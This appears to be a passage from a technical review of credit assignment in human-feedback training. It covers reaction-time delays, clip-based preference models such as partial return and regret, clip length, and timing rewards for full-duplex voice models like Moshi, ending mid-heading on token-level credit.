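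There is little evidence on how long the labeled interval should be. Sa and colleagues also tried starting the label two seconds before a takeover and the ignored period six seconds before. Both versions beat training on hand-marked mistakes alone, but the second also changed the target for a separate progress score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interval. The robot completed 17 of 20 sandwiches when the detector was used to choose training data and 14 of 20 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

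*RaC* (2025) tests more clearly what to do after a person takes over from the robot. In simulation, ending the episode when the person finished correcting the robot gave better results as data grew than letting the robot continue. The suggested reason is that the person leaves the robot in situations it would not have reached by itself, so the data collected afterward is less useful for training.

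### Omissions, slow trends and silence

Delay models assume that a person saw an event and then took time to respond, but an omission has no such event. In the example of the voice assistant that answered too late, the complaint came at frame 50, and a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds puts all the blame on frames 42 to 47, when the assistant was rightly letting the user speak. Deep TAMER's four-second window reaches back to the end of the question and puts about 60% of the blame on the long silence. But the window assigns as much blame to the first moment of waiting, which was reasonable, as to the last. When an agent has many possible actions, a penalty for what it did also doesn't show which action the person wanted.

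When a trend is slow, people respond after evidence has built up. If a robot drifts toward a wall for 20 seconds, someone may press "bad" only when it looks too close. The penalty then goes to the last half second, though those steps were no worse than the earlier ones. *Q-OIL* (2026) suggests that such late responses are common. Eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks, and they tended to take over after progress had stalled. The time between the start of a stall and a takeover includes how long the person was willing to wait, which a distribution of reaction times doesn't measure. Knox and Stone left open how to handle hidden behavior and delayed results.

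A trainer's silence is also ambiguous. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that trainers in earlier TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback at first but very little later, perhaps because they were satisfied or tired. TAMER makes no update when there is no signal, which avoids mistaking inattention for approval but also ignores any approval the trainer meant by staying silent. *MILE* (2025) instead models when people choose to intervene, so the robot can also learn from the steps at which they don't. This depends on the person watching the robot. An operator responsible for several robots may leave one alone because it is doing well or because another needs help.

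## Preference labels on clips of behavior

Asking people to compare two recorded clips removes the problem of reaction time, because the training algorithm receives each judgment with the exact steps they saw. But their judgment may depend on what happened before or after each clip.

### How one label reaches every step

The clips in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* lasted 1.5 seconds for simulated robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and about 1.7 seconds for Atari games (25 steps). The software sampled many pairs of clips and showed people the pairs for which the predictions of several copies of the reward model varied most. People could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell", in which case the researchers discarded the pair. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and 700 answers were enough to train the robots almost as well as the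 true reward did.

Two clips in a pair usually started in different situations, since the method doesn't require resetting the agent to a chosen state. Christiano and colleagues hid episode endings from the Atari agents because an ending reveals something about the goal. In effect, each agent learned from one continuous episode.

The method assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. Suppose the reward model gave the chosen clip a 73% chance of being preferred. Training then raises the predicted reward of every step in that clip by an amount proportional to the remaining 27%, and lowers every step in the other clip by the same amount. The first and last steps of a clip get the same adjustment because a sum doesn't depend on order.

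The model can tell steps apart only by combining many comparisons. If a robot stumbles once in a clip and people prefer the other clip, training lowers the predicted reward for the robot's normal steps too. Training raises it again when similar steps appear in clips that people prefer, while stumbles mostly appear in clips that people reject. Comparisons still don't determine a unique reward for each step, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Its method asks people for the reasons behind each choice and trains the model to predict those as well. It also compares only clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, which is possible in a simulator but rarely in a live stream.

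### What the cut hides

Suppose a car earns 1 for every step it drives, loses 50 if it crashes, and is 20 steps from its destination. In clip A, it drives three steps along an open road. In clip B, it starts from the same place and also drives three steps, but it turns toward a wall, and the clip ends when a crash is unavoidable but hasn't happened yet. Both clips have a partial return of 3, so the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, even though almost anyone would choose A.

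Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one in which the agent's decisions cost it less. If actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

Here V* is the value of a state if the agent makes the best possible choices from then on. The regret is 20 − (3 + 17) = 0 for clip A and 20 − (3 − 50) = 67 for clip B, so the regret model predicts that people will almost always choose A.

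The starting state can matter as much as the final one. In clip C, the car is already heading for the wall when the clip begins. It swerves and scrapes the wall, and the penalty of 3 cancels out its reward for driving, but no better escape was possible.

| Clip | Value at start | Rewards inside | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: open road | 20 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| B: turns toward the wall | 20 | 3 | −50 | 67 |
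| C: escapes with a scrape | 17 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts a 95% probability that clip B is preferred to clip C, although the car in B is about to crash and the car in C has just avoided a crash. The regret model predicts a preference for C.

Regret can also locate a mistake within a clip. If the crash in clip B becomes unavoidable on the second step, that step has a regret of 67 and the other two have none. But a label on the whole clip reflects only the total regret, so the algorithm has to infer each step's share from other comparisons or from estimates of V*.

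When chance affects the results, the formula above gives a good decision a bad score if it has bad luck. The general version adds up how much worse each action was, on average, than the best one available. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10, and the safe option pays nothing. Someone who always picks the better outcome ranks winning first, the safe option second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their choices don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges decisions would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9, because the gamble gains money on average only at 11.

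### What people's choices depend on

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game. A van moves around a ten-by-ten grid, losing 1 point for fuel at each step and 2 on brick roads. The game ends when the van reaches the destination, which earns 50 points, or hits a sheep, which loses 50. Participants then compared pairs of three-step clips. Knox and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

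The average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond roughly to giving people's actual choices a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted choices better than partial return, but neither model predicted them well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs of clips on which the two models disagree, so the gap might be smaller on randomly chosen pairs.

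A more flexible model, with separate weights for the start value, the rewards within the clip and the end value, reached a loss of 0.55. Relative to a weight of 1 for the rewards, the end value had a weight of 0.94 and the start value −0.53. The regret model would require 1 and −1, and partial return would require 0 for both. So people gave the end value nearly the full weight that the regret model requires, but gave the start value only about half. With these weights, clip A scores higher than clip C, although the car makes no mistakes in either. In a behavior stream, if a clip begins just after a mistake, the steps that were repairing the mistake could therefore get some of the blame for it.

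The choice of model also affected what the van learned. With fewer than about 100 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With more comparisons, both always did. But partial return worked only because some pairs included a clip in which the game ended early. Without those pairs, the policy learned with partial return scored −12.7 and the one learned with regret scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1.

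The failure comes from comparing clips of equal length. Adding the same number to every step's reward changes both sums equally, so no predicted preference changes. As with reward centering, this is harmless in a continuing task but not in one that ends. If the shift makes every step's reward positive, the van collects more reward by never arriving. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers who use partial return often force every task to have a fixed length.

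### When a learned advantage serves as a reward

Partial return has produced capable systems even though it describes people's preferences poorly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The partial return and regret models both score each step and compare the clips' total scores. If people judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return will still fit their choices, but the scores it learns will be advantages rather than rewards. An advantage here compares an action with the best one available, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. In clip B, the algorithm would learn 0, −67 and 0 instead of the true rewards of 1, 1 and 1.

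Using exact advantages as rewards doesn't change which behavior is best. The best action in every state earns 0 and nothing earns more, so an agent gets the highest total by always choosing the best action. This holds for any discount factor. Learning can also become easier because penalties come sooner. For example, a car is penalized when it turns toward a wall, before it crashes. In simulated grid tasks, Q-learning needed less experience with learned advantages than with the true rewards.

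Something similar may have happened with real people in the racing game Enduro. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely gets a reward. Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to favor clips in which the agent was making progress toward passing. In effect, these people did some of the credit assignment, and an agent trained on their choices outperformed one trained on the game's own score.

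However, learned advantages contain errors, so the best action in a state may have an advantage slightly above or below zero. Suppose a series of moves brings a robot back to where it started, and the learned advantages along this loop add up to +0.1. Without discounting, the robot can increase its total without limit by repeating the loop, so it never finishes. If every such loop has a negative total, the robot will finish as soon as it can, even when it should keep going.

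To test this, Knox and colleagues compared two uses of the same learned numbers in 1,080 simulated runs. One agent treated them as rewards to accumulate, and the other chose the action with the highest number in each state. Their performance differed in 75 runs, and the loop totals predicted which agent would do better in 73 of them. Extending the clips with steps after the end of the task, with the reward for those steps fixed at zero, moved the best action's number closer to zero but didn't remove the problem. In a continuing task, which has no ending to seek or avoid, an agent could still settle into a loop whose average reward looks high only because of an error.

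Companies have trained chatbots on preferences between complete replies, treating each reply as an episode. If the learned score is a reward, ignoring later turns is hard to justify, because a reply affects the rest of the conversation. The same analysis suggests that the score is instead an advantage, which already includes those effects. In that case, choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is correct. This reading requires raters to anticipate where a conversation will lead. The paper supports it with theory and grid experiments, but no chatbot data.

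### Steering people toward a model

A designer can also try to make people's judgments fit the algorithm. The instructions for the 2017 experiments did this to some extent by telling people to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. Both instructions encourage people to judge a clip by its partial return.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of steering people's choices in the delivery game. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, with about 40 people in each group. People chose more in line with whichever number they saw, and the rewards learned from those choices improved. This shows that people can be steered, but the method isn't practical because calculating either number requires the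 true rewards.

The second method taught people to calculate either partial return or regret themselves, with ten people in each group. Their choices again moved toward the model they had learned. When they then played a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards, only the partial-return training still had a significant effect on their choices. Fatigue may explain the difference, since the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people already followed the regret model fairly closely.

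The third method changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices toward partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them toward regret, but not significantly. With tunnels that sent the van to random places, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes moved choices significantly toward regret. The groups had only nine or ten people each, so the exact wordings matter less than the finding that wording can change the labels.

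People who learned to judge by partial return in the original game followed that model more closely, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the same weakness that made the van drive badly when no clip ended early.

### How long a clip should be

A choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, however long the clips are. A designer who can show 600 steps in total can ask for 30 comparisons of ten-step clips or three comparisons of 100-step clips. Shorter clips give more labels, and each label covers fewer steps. But viewers have to guess more about the context of a shorter clip.

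Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more useful per clip but much less useful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, while for longer clips the judging time grew in proportion to length. The researchers therefore chose roughly the shortest length at which this initial time no longer made up most of the judging time. In a test with simulated labels on robot tasks, single frames gave much worse results than the same number of clips. In the game Q\*bert, the agent trained with human labels failed to beat the first level, possibly because the very short clips were confusing.

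A clip length that suits one kind of behavior may be useless for another. In the example of the voice assistant that answered too late, the silence lasted 27 frames, but a 1.5-second clip would contain only about 19. A listener could hear nothing but silence and not know that a question had come before it.

Longer clips can help even when judging them is effortless. Knox and colleagues tested clips of 1 to 20 steps in 30 grid tasks, using simulated labelers who perfectly followed either the partial return model or the regret model. Longer clips clearly improved learning with partial return, presumably because more of an action's consequences fell inside the clip. They made little difference with regret, which includes those consequences at any clip length. The number of comparisons stayed the same, so longer clips also meant more steps to watch, and the test doesn't show which length makes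 the best use of a person's time.

Clips could instead follow the structure of the task, for example by ending when a robot has finished folding a sleeve. Marking such boundaries by hand is slow. *ARM* (2026) reports that five annotators labeled 100 samples in an eight-hour shift when they had to mark exact boundaries between subtasks, and 250 when they only had to choose one of three progress labels.

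*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) treats fixed clip length as a trade-off between two errors. Its preference model adds the rewards inside a clip to the viewer's estimate of the rewards the agent will get afterward if it keeps behaving the same way. Unlike regret, this doesn't require the viewer to know the best possible behavior. But it doesn't account for the starting state, which influenced people in the delivery game.

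SP3O trains the policy without a reward model. It cuts each run into clips of equal length, pairs them up and collects several judgments on each pair. If 73% of the judgments favor the first clip, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that its total is about 1 higher than the second's. SP3O then makes all the actions in the first clip more probable in proportion to this difference, with a correction for how much the policy has changed since the recording. If the estimates of later reward are accurate, comparing clips changes the policy in the same direction, on average, as training on the full return.

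For clips of L steps and a total of N steps shown, the error in the policy's estimated value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

where ν is the largest error in a viewer's estimate of what comes after the clip. The first term grows with L because longer clips mean fewer comparisons. The second shrinks because a longer clip leaves less to guess. Suppose γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, ν = 20 and people watch 100,000 steps. The bound is 19.2 for 20-step clips, 11.3 for 200-step clips and 13.7 for 500-step clips. If people watch only 10,000 steps, 20-step clips do better than 200-step clips, with bounds of 25.1 and 29.9.

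The best clip length also rose with the labeling budget in experiments on HalfCheetah, where Assmus and colleagues tried clips of 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, averaging over 4,000 runs. On the longest versions of three robot tasks, SP3O beat whole-run comparison methods at one or more of its clip lengths. Comparing sentences instead of complete passages brought similar benefits in text. A simulator produced all the robot preferences, with 50 judgments per pair, using the rewards from the rest of each recording. Real viewers would have to guess those later rewards, and their guesses might get worse as clips get shorter, but the bound assumes the same maximum error at every length.

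## Timing and content in overlapping speech

When a listener picks the better of two recorded calls, that one choice reflects both what the assistant said and when it said it. A good answer can come at a bad moment, so a designer who wants to fix the timing without making the answers worse has to judge them separately. This is hardest for full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time and have no turns to separate one decision from the next.

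### Silence as an action

Like the voice assistant that answered too late, Kyutai's full-duplex model Moshi runs in 80-millisecond frames. In each frame it produces a slice of audio and one text token that guides its speech. Jung and colleagues explain in the HiPLEX paper that this token can be content (a word or piece of a word), padding that fills a frame without adding content, or a marker that ends a run of padding. To stay silent for two seconds, Moshi has to output padding about 25 times. Each of these outputs has a probability, so training can make silence more or less likely, just as it can a word.

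In the paper's worked example, padding has a probability of 49% in one frame, the end-of-padding marker has 11%, and the words "hello", "yes" and "thanks" share the other 40%. If the model says "hello" too early and training lowers the probability of that word, the probabilities of "yes" and padding both rise, so the model may learn to start just as early with a different word.

Padding also occurs during speech, because a word can last several frames. A run of padding therefore doesn't prove that the assistant was silent, and Jung and colleagues detect silence from the generated audio instead. *STEERDUPLEX* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps padding tokens in the training objective of its Moshi-based model, because leaving them out would remove credit from decisions to pause or start speaking.

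A backchannel is a short sound or word, such as "uh-huh", that a listener uses to show attention without trying to take a turn. In a barge-in, the user starts talking over the assistant to take the turn. An assistant should yield to a barge-in, meaning stop and let the user speak, but keep talking through a backchannel, although both begin with the user talking over it. It also has to tell a pause for breath from the end of a question.

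People don't agree on the right timing either. Jung and colleagues found that 52% of speaker changes overlapped in a collection of telephone calls, with a median gap of about zero. In two collections of face-to-face conversations, about a third overlapped, with median gaps of 0.3 and 0.7 seconds.

### One label for a whole utterance

The simplest approach gives the complete reply one label and applies it to everything the model did. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, do this for a model that alternates between taking in a short block of the user's audio and generating a block of its own. They add up the log-probabilities of the blocks:

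log π(reply) = Σ log π(block | everything heard and said before it)

They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model:

margin = log π(preferred reply) − log π(rejected reply)

loss = −log σ(β · [margin now − margin before training])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the margin. As with labels on clips, the loss reinforces every block of the preferred reply equally, including any awkward pause.

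Holding the rest of a reply fixed narrows what a label can refer to. Arora and colleagues built about 166,000 pairs from real telephone conversations, choosing the better reply with automatic measures of relevance, sound quality, clarity and emotional match. In pairs for the last three measures, both replies have the same words, so the label can only concern how they sound. In a turn-based model, training on sound quality pairs alone raised the predicted quality score from 2.16 to 3.06. Training on emotion pairs alone improved the emotional match, but training on all four kinds of pairs together made it worse than before training.

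For the block-by-block model, the average rating from a language model judge rose only from 5.95 to 6.00 out of 10, while a measure of word overlap with human replies rose from 19.8 to 23.1. These tests measure content, so they don't show whether whole-utterance labels can teach timing. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (2025), by researchers at Kyutai, used preference data from real use. According to Arora and colleagues, the researchers transcribed users' conversations with a deployed full-duplex system, had a language model judge the replies, and improved factuality, safety and coherence by training on those judgments.

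### Reducing each frame to speech or silence

Timing can also have its own reward, calculated from the recording. *ASPIRin* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calculates it by multiplying two fractions: the share of the assistant's utterances that overlap the user's speech by no more than a second, and the share that begin within a second of the user's last utterance.

Ordinary GRPO uses this reward to change the probability of the exact tokens the model produced. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained this way answers a question about exercise with a ramble about a friend's dog, full of "you know". ASPIRin instead groups all padding tokens into one action, silence, and all other tokens into another, speech. Training then adjusts the choice between the two actions without favoring any particular word. However, the published formula adds up the tokens' raw scores before converting them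 to probabilities, which doesn't give the model's actual probability of speaking.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, ASPIRin reduced the share of repeated words from 30.3% to 20.2%, of repeated two-word sequences from 11.7% to 5.4%, and of repeated three-word sequences from 7.2% to 2.9%. Similarity between different replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.369 to 0.343.

Hsiao and colleagues measured timing on Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of short test conversations. The benchmark's takeover rate is the share of clips in which the assistant takes a turn, which is a fault if the user has only paused. In natural pauses, Moshi's takeover rate was 50% before training, 70% after ordinary GRPO and 49% after ASPIRin. Its delay after an interruption fell from 1.16 seconds to 0.61 with ordinary GRPO and 0.99 with ASPIRin. Ordinary GRPO therefore made the assistant respond faster but also speak during more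 of the user's pauses, while ASPIRin mostly avoided that problem and improved only slightly on the original model.

ASPIRin changes which action receives credit, but it still gives every frame the same advantage, and a two-minute training recording contains 1,500 frames. The experiments also used only two samples per group, so the better and worse samples received equal and opposite advantages, however small the difference between the samples.

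### Training only near events

DuplexPO, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, limits training to short windows. It starts from recordings of two people and has the model play one of them. If that person spoke from time a to time b, the window in frames is

start = max(end of previous window, ⌊(a − L) / Δ⌋)

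end = min(⌊(b + B) / Δ⌋, ⌊(a(next) − L) / Δ⌋)

Here Δ is 0.08 seconds, L is 1 second before the person's speech, B is 2 seconds after it, and a(next) is the time the person next spoke. The symbols ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The model receives the recorded conversation up to the start of the window, generates four continuations, and learns only from its choices inside the window.

The reward is a weighted sum of scores for starting a turn, giving a backchannel, yielding to a barge-in and avoiding certain bad patterns, such as an unwarranted start. The first three apply only when the window contains the matching event. The score for starting a turn is

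exp(−τ² / (2σ²))

where τ is how many seconds later than the person the model started, and σ is a tolerance that is smaller for early starts than for late ones. A backchannel scores 1 if it falls where the person gave one, and less the further away it is. The yielding score falls from 0 toward −1 the longer the model keeps talking after a barge-in.

Some evidence supports the smaller tolerance for early starts. Li and colleagues shifted one speaker's timing in 26 recorded calls and asked a language model to choose between versions. The model chose the original over a version one second early in 21 calls, and over a version one second late in 18. But the score uses one person's timing as the target, even though another person might reasonably have waited longer.

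On other telephone calls, DuplexPO started speaking an average of 0.69 seconds from when the person did, compared with 0.98 seconds for a model with only supervised training. It ended its backchannels in time in every case, up from 57%. In tests with hesitant users, its delay fell from 7.3 to 0.24 seconds, and the share of its starts that interrupted them fell from 8% to 5%. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests rose slightly. Training a model to imitate the same kind of conversations, without reward, made its timing worse on the telephone calls. The experiments don't compare windows with whole-conversation credit under the same reward, so they show that the combination works but not how much the windows contribute.

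Li and colleagues varied the window's boundaries. A longer lead before the event sharply lowered the average training reward, while changing the time after it made a difference of at most 0.02. They conclude that training should stay close to the event. But the reward depends on the window. With a lead of three seconds, the model can start 2.5 seconds early and score close to zero, which is impossible with a lead of one second because the recorded conversation is still playing at that point. The same policy can therefore earn less in a longer window without being worse in conversation. Testing the finished models on the same calls would show whether training with a longer lead makes them worse.

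A learned reward model worked less well than these explicit rules. Li and colleagues used a separate speech model to label the user's audio with states such as idle or speaking, then scored whether the assistant's choices suited those states. On the face-to-face conversations, the assistant trained this way started 85% of its turns, compared with 98% under the explicit rules and 92% with supervised training alone. The labels described the user's state, which is only indirect evidence of whether the assistant was right to start or stop speaking in a particular frame.

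### Matching credit to the mistake

HiPLEX places credit according to what went wrong. It gives each frame the timing advantage

A(t) = Σ w(k) · A(k) · M(k, t)

where k runs over separate scores, such as one for delay and one for speaking too early. A(k) is the advantage for that score, w(k) is its weight, and M(k, t) is 1 if the frame should receive credit for it and 0 otherwise.

If an answer is late, M selects the frames between the end of the user's turn and the start of the answer. If the answer is timely, M selects only the frame in which it starts. A penalty for talking during the user's pause applies to the frames containing that speech, and a penalty for failing to yield applies to speech that overlaps the user's. If a backchannel goes on too long, the penalty applies only to the part after the first second.

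Timing and wording also receive separate advantages. The probability of a word equals the probability of choosing any content token, multiplied by the probability of that word among the content tokens. In the earlier example, "hello" has a probability of 40% × 46% ≈ 18%. Timing advantages change only the first factor. Wording advantages, which are based on a language model's rating of the reply's relevance, change only the second.

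The voice assistant that answered too late shows how the three credit rules differ. These methods don't need the user's irritated "forget it" at frame 50, because they score timing from the recording and compare each reply with others sampled from the same moment. Suppose the late reply gets an advantage of −1.

Whole-reply credit gives −1 to all 50 frames. Suppose a person would have answered from frame 4 to frame 20. A fixed window like DuplexPO's adds one second before and two seconds after, so it runs from frame −9 to frame 44 and includes ten frames in which the user was still finishing the question and silence was correct. Event-based credit gives −1 to frames 1 to 27 for the late answer and does not penalize the start at frame 28. If the designer also labels the user's second question as an interruption, frames 28 to 40 get a separate penalty.

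| Credit rule | Before the question ended | Waiting (frames 1–27) | Talking over the user (28–40) | Silent after giving way (41–50) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole reply | 0 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| Fixed window | 10 | 27 | 13 | 4 |
| Event-based: late answer | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Event-based: failure to yield | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

The table shows how many frames of each kind receive the penalty. Only event-based credit avoids discouraging the assistant from giving way. If the assistant had instead answered at frame 4 and done better than the other samples, event-based credit would reward only frame 4.

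Event-based credit still penalizes the first frame of waiting as much as the last. HiPLEX balances this with other training examples in which the user only hesitates and silence earns credit. The model then has to learn to tell these situations apart from the user's voice.

### What happens when only the credit rule changes

Jung and colleagues tested several credit rules on Moshi. The last four rows of the table use the same rewards and the same split between timing and wording, and differ only in which frames receive timing credit. The "random frames" rule chooses about as many frames as the event-based rule, but without regard to events.

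| Credit rule | Takeovers in pauses | Takeovers instead of backchannels | Turns answered | Delay after interruption | Judged quality (0–5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary GRPO | 45% | 31% | 99% | 0.66 s | 3.94 |
| All frames | 26% | 46% | 96% | 0.87 s | 4.33 |
| Fixed window | 46% | 38% | 93% | 0.47 s | 4.27 |
| Random frames | 3% | 9% | 7% | 3.28 s | 3.58 |
| Event-based | 31% | 13% | 100% | 0.44 s | 4.08 |

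When credit went to random frames, the model almost stopped talking. It had the fewest takeovers but answered only 7% of turns, so crediting fewer frames is not enough by itself. Event-based credit gave the best overall balance, though not the best result on every measure. Compared with event-based credit, crediting all frames led to fewer takeovers in pauses and better-rated answers, but also to slower responses after interruptions and many more takeovers where a brief "uh-huh" would have been enough.

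These results come from single training runs. Jung and colleagues repeated three of the rules with three random seeds each. Takeovers in pauses averaged 33% with event-based credit, 50% with a fixed window and 50% with ordinary GRPO. Takeovers instead of backchannels averaged 11%, 26% and 30%. Event-based credit therefore still produced fewer takeovers of both kinds, but its apparent speed advantage over the fixed window disappeared. The delay after an interruption was about the same for the two, at 0.47 and 0.48 seconds, and the fixed window had higher judged quality, at 4.30 compared with 3.91. The team didn't repeat the all-frames or random-frames runs, and the 5-point gap in pause takeovers between all-frames and event-based credit is smaller than the variation between seeds.

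The fixed window was also a new implementation with HiPLEX's own rewards and data, so its results are weak evidence about DuplexPO as a whole. Part of HiPLEX's gain over ordinary GRPO comes from a higher learning rate. When ordinary GRPO used the same rate, it no longer took over instead of backchanneling, and its delay after interruptions fell to 0.46 seconds, though it still took over in 43% of pauses. The score for turns answered is a weak test because it also counts speech that began before the user had finished.

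The comparison of credit rules covers only Moshi. Jung and colleagues also applied HiPLEX to PersonaPlex, a model built on the same architecture. There it reduced takeovers in pauses from 44% under ordinary GRPO to 22%, but it also reduced the share of turns answered from 88% to 71%. PersonaPlex had become nearly silent during training with Moshi's settings, and it recovered only after the researchers gave more weight to starting to speak.

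HiPLEX separates timing from wording, but its wording still got worse when Jung and colleagues removed the reward for relevance. Its judged quality fell to 2.33, and 9.8% of its three-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.7% for ordinary GRPO without that reward. This seems to conflict with ASPIRin, where grouping tokens into speech and silence reduced repetition. In both systems, decisions about timing and wording share the same network, so an update to one can change the other. The experiments also differed in their data, rewards, learning rates and number of trained parameters, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Grouping the tokens can reduce repetition, but it doesn't reliably prevent it.

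### Calculating the chance of stopping

All these methods sample several replies and compare their rewards. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, point out in work from October 2026 that some timing rewards don't need sampling. Suppose the user speaks over the assistant, and the reward depends only on whether the assistant stops within two seconds. If it makes K decisions in that time and stops at each with probability p(k), provided it hasn't stopped already, the chance that it stops is

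S = 1 − (1 − p(1)) · (1 − p(2)) · … · (1 − p(K))

Their method, window likelihood, minimizes −log S when the user interrupts and −log(1 − S) when the user gives a backchannel. It still samples the words the assistant would say, because the stop probabilities depend on them.

Suppose the assistant makes five decisions and has a 1% chance of stopping at each. The probability S that it stops for an interruption is then 4.9%. If GRPO samples 16 continuations, there is a 45% chance that none of them stops. All 16 rewards are then equal, and the model learns nothing from one of its worst mistakes. Window likelihood gives a loss of 3.0 and a strong gradient toward stopping because it uses the logarithm of S. The gradient of S itself would also be small when S is small. On Lychee-FD, one of the four models in the experiments, 72% of GRPO's training windows gave no signal.

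The method also doesn't require choosing the frame in which the assistant should have acted. Hu and colleagues use the same formula for the probability that the assistant starts speaking within two seconds of the user's first utterance. If the voice assistant that answered late had a 2% chance of starting in each of 25 frames, its chance of answering in time was 40%. Training raises this overall probability, and starting in any of the frames counts as answering in time.

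To test where credit should go, Hu and colleagues also trained Lychee-FD with GRPO under three rules. They then tested its responses to recorded interruptions and backchannels. In a separate test, the user asked one question and then stayed silent for 100 seconds.

| Training | Stops for interruptions | Stops for backchannels | Starts talking again in the silence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85% | 51% | 2.5% |
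| GRPO, whole reply | 61% | 0.3% | 100% |
| GRPO, only while speaking | 73% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GRPO, only in the window | 67% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Window likelihood | 96% | 13% | 0% |

After training with whole-reply credit, the model talked into the silence for an average of 46 seconds, sometimes answering a question nobody had asked. The reward depended only on whether the model stopped within the window, but the credit also applied to its later decisions about whether to start speaking. Crediting those later decisions probably caused the behavior, since limiting credit to the frames in which the model was speaking removed it.

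Limiting the credit didn't fix the other problem. Under all three GRPO rules, the model became less likely to stop at all, which reduced mistakes on backchannels but increased them on interruptions. Window likelihood reduced both kinds of mistake on all four models. The comparison with GRPO isn't entirely even, because window likelihood trained on 8 to 16 times as many different windows and had extra terms for other timing decisions. Most configurations were trained only once, and the window-only version of GRPO did not reproduce DuplexPO.

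Window likelihood also works only when a designer can write the reward as a function of probabilities the model produces. It therefore doesn't apply directly to Moshi, which has no explicit decision to stop, or to a reward based on the user's irritation.

### Rewards that empty speech can satisfy

An assistant can speak at the right time without saying anything useful. Tyagi and colleagues found that rewards used in isolation allow empty speech, and that a model can raise its interruption score by yielding when it should keep talking. For example, an assistant that stops at every "uh-huh" will also stop every time a user really interrupts.

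They therefore combined several requirements. Yielding earns credit only if the assistant was speaking before the interruption, so constant silence earns nothing. Audio checks reject silent or distorted output, and a language model rates the transcript. Another reward favors a first response of about four seconds. A second training stage adds a bonus for continuing to speak through backchannels and background noise, again with a four-second target. This target could favor a padded answer over a good two-second one, so the language model's rating of the content is still needed.

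On test recordings separate from the training data, the share of correct responses after an interruption rose from 72.5% to 82.5% over the two stages. The assistant kept talking through 81% of backchannels, up from 71%, and spoke during 9% of artificial pauses, down from 26.5%. Its recovery after background speech barely changed, going from 60% to 59%.

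## Tokens, segments and turns in language-model training

A text model that writes one reply to one prompt has no timing to learn, and its episodes have clear boundaries. A designer still has to decide how finely to divide each episode. Each reward or advantage can apply to the whole reply, a sentence, a phrase or a token. For an agent that alternates between writing and using tools, it can also apply to a turn, meaning one model response and its tool call.

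### From one decision to thousands

A reply can be treated as a single decision, in which the model reads the prompt, chooses a reply and receives a reward. It can also be treated as a series of decisions, one per token. The state is then the prompt plus the text so far, and each choice adds one token to it. As Yang and colleagues point out, the next state is fully predictable from the current state and the chosen token, so all the randomness lies in the model's choices.

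By itself, this choice changes nothing. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

∇ log π(reply) = Σ ∇ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Multiplying the left side by the reply's advantage gives the same update as multiplying every term on the right by it. The choice of unit matters when different tokens get different advantages, or when the training code averages or limits the terms in a way that depends on where units begin and end.

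*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. The reasoning answers in this literature range from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, and one software agent averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Some methods divide credit within such long runs by restarting from a partial answer many times and measuring how often the completed answers succeed. Others train a model to score each step or assign credit in hindsight.

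### Averaging the loss

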